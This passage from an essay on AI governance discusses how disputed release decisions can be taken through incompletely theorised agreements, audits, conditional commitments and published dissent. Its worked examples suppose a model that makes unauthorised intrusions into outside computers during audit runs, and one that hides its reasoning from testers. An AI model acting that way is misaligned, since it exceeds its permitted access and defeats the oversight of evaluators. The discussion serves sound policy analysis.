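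The same suspicion applies to his opponents. Zuckerberg says that Meta has committed most of its computing power to products, so Meta would give up little by asking other companies to do the same. Business Day notes that AI executives spent heavily on the midterm campaign while Trump was resisting limits on their industry. These interests don't make any of the premises false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

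Employees who didn't sign the letter are missing as well. According to figures that thezvi quotes, which use LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, signatories made up 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their careers or not seen the letter.

The table has an entry for public opinion but lists almost no reasons for it. In the polls that Hendrix compared, majorities said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. More recently, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so their leaders may read this as support for regulation. But the question combined AI with data centres, which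 many people oppose because of electricity bills, water and farmland. Voters who object to a local data centre may have no opinion about recursive self-improvement.

The table includes nobody who speaks for hospitals whose servers a swarm might attack, patients waiting for a treatment, or programmers who expect to lose their jobs. It also leaves out Chinese developers and officials, although other people's arguments depend on what they would do. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Officials could use the same contacts to ask under what conditions China would slow down and what inspections it would allow. Until they have an answer, Trump and Amodei are both guessing about one of the main premises they disagree on.

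## How can a decision be taken while the disagreement stands?

Congress can't wait for China's answer before deciding whether to require a waiting period for new models, and Anthropic has to decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. Both will have to act while people still disagree about forecasts and how much risk is worth taking. A group in that position can look for a measure that its members support for different reasons.

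### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one. For example, two judges may disagree about why free speech matters and still agree that a city can't ban a particular march. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. It can require less than meta-consensus, since the parties needn't accept each other's deeper reasons as legitimate.

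People can also agree on an abstract formula but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives "equality under the law" as an example, and thinks such formulas help people write constitutions. They are much less useful to someone who has to decide next week whether to release a model.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They considered two groups of researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about much more capable future systems. For such an agreement, they required that the dispute be unlikely to end soon and that a practical problem need urgent attention. Both groups might support limits on secretive tools that shape what people see and believe, the first to protect people from manipulation now and the second to prevent one generation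 from using such tools to impose its values on all later ones.

Stix and Maas believe that policymakers listen more to researchers who present a united front. They point to the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, agreed closely on concrete policies, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and left people with a caricature of their field. However, a few selected cases can't establish that unity caused the different outcomes.

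The agreement also has to be specific. Under a certification scheme with named safety tests, developers know what they have to do, whereas "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas call a vague agreement the worst of both worlds, because it discourages people from discussing their differences without producing a policy. They also admit that a quick deal on one policy might end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another, and that not everyone will accept that AI issues are urgent enough to justify the risk.

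### An audit that both sides want

Suppose a developer and the hospital's head of computer security disagree about how often a model may take a serious unauthorised step, such as entering an outside computer. The developer would release the model if this happens in fewer than five runs in 10,000, while the security head would require fewer than one. Neither can persuade the other, but both agree to an independent audit before release. The developer expects a good result that will reassure customers, and the security head expects the auditor to find faults that the developer missed.

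The auditor carries out 40,000 runs. The table shows three possible results, each with its 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| Serious steps found | Rate per 10,000 runs | 95% interval | Developer | Security head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–0.9 | release | release |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.2–4.6 | release | refuse |
| 40 | 10 | 7.1–13.6 | refuse | refuse |

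The developer and the security head have agreed to hold an audit, but not on what should follow from it. If the auditor finds no serious steps, or finds 40, they will still agree on whether the model passed. If the auditor finds ten, the developer will announce that the model has passed and the security head will say that it has failed, and each will be right by their own limit. More runs probably wouldn't help, because the whole uncertainty interval already lies between the two limits.

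They might then argue about which cases are serious. In three of the ten, say, the model read a file on an outside computer but changed nothing. Without those cases the count is seven and the interval runs from 0.7 to 3.6, so the security head can no longer be confident that the model exceeds her limit. Unlike before the audit, each side now knows which definition of "serious" would help it, so this is a bad time to choose one.

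Stix and Maas warn that incompletely theorised agreements can be brittle, because people who set aside their reasons may not notice where those reasons will lead them to disagree. The external audits in the White House accord carry the same risk if a company and outsiders disagree about whether an auditor's findings are tolerable.

### Fixing the response before the result

The developer and the security head could have made a conditional commitment, which settles in advance what someone will do if a specified test gives a specified result. It needs a definition of what counts, a deadline, and a person other than the developer to judge whether the condition is met. For example, they could have agreed that a rate below one means release, a rate above five means no release, and a rate in between means only vetted customers get the model for three months while the auditor continues testing.

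Disagreement about the facts can make such a deal easier. Suppose that a three-month restriction would cost the developer $200 million, and that the developer sees only a 5% chance of a result that would trigger it. By its own estimate, the promise costs

0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

The security head thinks the chance is 60%, so she expects a good deal of protection from the promise. An unconditional restriction would cost the developer the full $200 million, and she would refuse an unconditional release. If they both thought the chance was 60%, the developer would expect the promise to cost $120 million and might not agree to it.

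They still disagree about acceptable risk, so they have to bargain over the middle band. They may find this easier before the audit, when neither knows whom the result will favour. But the developer has probably run its own tests and has a better idea of how the audit will turn out, so it should have to share its test results before they settle the terms.

A company can also change a promise it made only to itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A contract or a law is harder to change. And a commitment covers only what its drafters anticipated. For example, if the auditor finds no break-ins but discovers that the model hides its reasoning from testers, the condition isn't met and the developer may release the model.

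### Leaving opponents less to reject

When parties have to bargain over a middle band, or over any policy that one side dislikes, they can ask which version the other side would have least reason to reject. In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 4*, the political theorists Dennis Thompson and Amy Gutmann call this an economy of moral disagreement. In their view, someone who defends a policy on moral grounds should look for the justification that rejects as little as possible of what opponents believe. They call the broader practice moral accommodation.

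Suppose the company in the earlier example sides with the biological weapons specialist over the civil-liberties lawyer and decides to search users' conversations for planned attacks. The specialist could propose that staff read every conversation, or that an automated filter look for instructions about a few dangerous pathogens, with no human reading a conversation until an outside reviewer approves. If the filter would catch nearly as many plots, accommodation means choosing it. The specialist should also defend it as a narrow exception to privacy, without claiming that privacy doesn't matter. The lawyer may still object, but she has less to object to than if staff read everything.

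Accommodation depends on finding a version of the decision that requires the winning side to give up little. It also requires people to separate public-spirited objections from self-interested ones, since a company could otherwise present its lost sales as a moral concern. Thompson and Gutmann cite a British and an American commission on fetal tissue research, which they say showed mutual respect to the extent that their members recognised values on both sides. These examples illustrate the idea but do not test whether accommodation works.

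Thompson and Gutmann accept that moral argument can turn an ordinary dispute into a fight over principle. They say people should leave principles out when only costs are at stake, but can't avoid them when a policy excludes a group. People might be able to settle a dispute over the price of GPT-6 Cyber without arguing about principles, but they couldn't avoid them in debating a rule that denied it to hospitals in poor countries.

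In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, the philosopher Simon Căbulea May (2005) raises the deeper objection that people have only pragmatic reasons, such as needing their opponents' votes, to make a moral compromise. By moral compromise he means accepting a policy that one still thinks morally worse, because others disagree. If an opponent shows someone that her policy was mistaken, she should correct it, but that isn't a compromise. May criticizes Gutmann and Thompson's suggestion that a state could fund abortions only from the taxes of people who support abortion rights. He thinks that if full public funding is right, reasonable opposition doesn't make it less right.

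On May's view, a Congress with enough votes for a 90-day waiting period would have no reason to settle for 60 days merely because the minority sincerely objected. It might have a pragmatic reason if the minority could repeal the law after the next election. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* replies that there are principled reasons to compromise, and that they can matter more when people disagree. No experiment will settle this philosophical dispute. It matters most in practice when one side can win without the other, because parties who need each other have a reason to compromise on either view.

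### Voting and publishing the dissent

Sometimes no version of a policy satisfies enough people, and a body with authority has to vote. Courts decide by majority, and in many countries judges in the minority can publish their reasons. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to dissent when it upheld racial segregation on trains. His published argument was still available in 1954, when the Court ruled against segregation in public schools, though the Court's reasoning differed from his.

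The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates and publishes its members' different recommendations, with the reasons for them. Stirling noted this in 2010 and asked why scientific committees don't normally do the same. The committee has an advantage over a body that decides about AI models, because it can change the rate at a later meeting if the dissenters turn out to be right, whereas nobody can recall a model's published weights.

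Published dissent is most useful when somebody can revisit the decision. Suppose a five-member panel votes three to two to let a developer offer a model through its own servers. One dissenter writes that 40,000 test runs are too few to reveal a rare fault. The other writes that people who never agreed to the risk deserve a stricter limit. If the model breaks into a company's computers a month later, the panel can start with the first dissent and ask whether more runs would have found the fault. The second dissent doesn't depend on whether a break-in happens, and a later panel with different members might adopt it.

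Dissenters also need protection. Stirling served on Britain's 2003 review of the science of GM crops, which openly described gaps in knowledge and differences of opinion. He found that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to lose outright. But the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and he wrote seven years later that the experiment hadn't been repeated. This is a first-hand account of one committee, by a member with strong views about how committees should work.

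### What advisers should hand over

A panel that votes usually relies on advisers, who can narrow its choice before it meets. An appraisal *closes down* a question when it ends in a single recommendation, and *opens it up* when it shows how different assumptions lead to different choices. Stirling's *Opening up or closing down?* argues that this distinction matters equally for expert analysis and public participation. For example, a citizens' assembly that has to produce a consensus report can close down a question as firmly as a risk assessment can.

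Stirling's best evidence against single recommendations comes from energy policy. He collected 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave a narrow range of uncertainty or no range at all, but results differed between studies by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study could not have known how much its results depended on its assumptions.

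He wants advice to be *plural and conditional*, presenting each reasonable interpretation of the evidence and stating the assumptions, values and questions it depends on. Advisers should separate optimistic from pessimistic cases, and say whether they are answering "what is safest?", "is this tolerable?" or "is this worse than what we have now?" They can also show how the answer changes with the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty.

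For a decision about model weights, an adviser might rate each outcome out of 100 without claiming to know how quickly hospitals will repair their software. The figures are invented.

| Option | Quick repairs | Slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 90 | 0 |
| Publish after four months | 75 | 35 |
| Keep private | 45 | 45 |

Someone who aims for the best possible outcome would publish the weights now, while someone who wants the worst outcome to be as good as possible would keep them private. A third rule is to minimise regret, the gap between an option's outcome and the best outcome any option would have produced in the same circumstances. Regret could reach 45 if the weights are published now and repairs are slow, or if they are kept private and repairs are quick. Publishing after four months never leads to a regret of more than 15, so someone following this rule would choose it.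 An adviser who recommended one option would be choosing a rule on the minister's behalf.

Stirling recalls civil servants telling him that results set out this way would be "absolutely no use" in practical policymaking. When he finally presented his GM results to Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, she welcomed them. Her reaction doesn't show how most ministers would respond, but it suggests that officials may underestimate what ministers can handle.

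### People with different priorities

Some disputes are about what deserves attention first, and people can often act on several priorities at once. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Other researchers replied that it emphasised speculative dangers over harms that AI was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the two camps overlap and that many people belong to neither. They suggest five ways to work across the divide:

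- Give different concerns to different teams, so that one government office can work on biased hiring software while another works on break-ins.
- Work together on shared goals, such as legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.
- Test disputed claims where possible, for example by measuring how much current models increase the risk of bioterrorism.
- Say publicly when the other side is right, or when one's own side is wrong. Someone who does this is a "surprising validator", and may encourage colleagues who have been privately thinking the same thing.
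- Create democratic processes so that no one community controls the outcome.

The first suggestion suits a dispute over priorities much better than a dispute over one decision. Two offices can study bias and break-ins at the same time, but one can't release a model while the other withholds it. Bristow and colleagues say that their general lessons also apply to disputes between people who want faster AI development and people who want caution. Separate teams would do little for those disputes, though joint testing might help.

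They give examples of each strategy but no evidence of how well it reduces conflict. Their claim that more reliable evidence reduces disagreement needs qualifying, because the most numerate people in the experiment disagreed most about gun control. The fourth strategy is probably the easiest to try. Meta's chief scientist came close to using it when he signed the July letter, although he may not have known how strongly Zuckerberg would later oppose an industry-wide slowdown.

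### Who gains while people talk?

Critics of all these methods can point out that delay is also a choice. While a panel gathers everyone's reasons, the developer can usually continue training, hire more staff and sign up customers who will object to any later restriction. This criticism has some historical support. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, lists technologies that became hard to displace once they had a lead, including the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor. These cases are evidence that early choices can crowd out alternatives, but not of how much a few weeks of discussion would matter.

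Whether delay favours the developer depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. If the developer may release by default, it gains from every extra week of talks. If it has to wait for an agreement, opponents can stop the release by refusing to finish the talks. The parties could set a deadline and choose the default by asking which mistake would be easier to undo. That argument supports holding back the weights during the talks but perhaps allowing limited access through the developer's servers, since the developer can shut that off. The drawback is that some patients may be waiting for research that the open weights would have made possible.

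Stirling also denies that opening up a question has to take longer. Committees spend hours negotiating a common interpretation, and he thinks they could often record their differences faster. This is plausible, but he bases it on his experience of committees, not on a comparison of decision times.

A careful record of dissent could also make a decision look legitimate even if the developer made it before hearing the objections. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could give their opinion about a work target thought the procedure fairer than students who couldn't, even if they spoke only after the experimenter had set the target. They thought it fairer still if they spoke beforehand. A developer could therefore gain goodwill by publishing objections to a release that it had already promised its customers.

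The best reply is to make such a record harder to misuse. The developer could be required to disclose, before anyone contributes, which contracts it has signed and which options remain open. It could also be required to state what evidence would change its decision, and later to answer each main objection. Readers could then compare the dates. These safeguards seem sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether they stop a sponsor from exploiting a consultation. People could also refuse to take part, but the sponsor could then say that nobody objected.

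Stronger parties can also influence which disagreements enter the record. Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk can benefit AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting investors, and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. That benefit doesn't show whether the risk is real, but a developer might publish a long exchange about human extinction and leave out a dispute over whether it had the right to train on authors' books.

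There is some evidence that people who run consultations filter what others see. Gelauff found that Polis conveners rejected many of the statements participants submitted, though perhaps often for good reasons. Someone independent of the developer could make abuse easier to spot by keeping the record, letting any affected person propose an issue, and publishing a list of rejected issues with the reason for each.

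Weaker parties may still stay away. Writing a useful objection takes time and technical help, which a hospital can pay for more easily than a programmer who has just lost her job, so the organisers might have to fund both. Some people will also fear the consequences of being named. Bristow and colleagues withheld the names of everyone who commented on their paper because the subject was sensitive, even though those people were only giving feedback on a draft. An independent record-keeper could check who contributors are and publish their reasons without their names, but readers would then find it harder to tell whether a contributor had something to gain.
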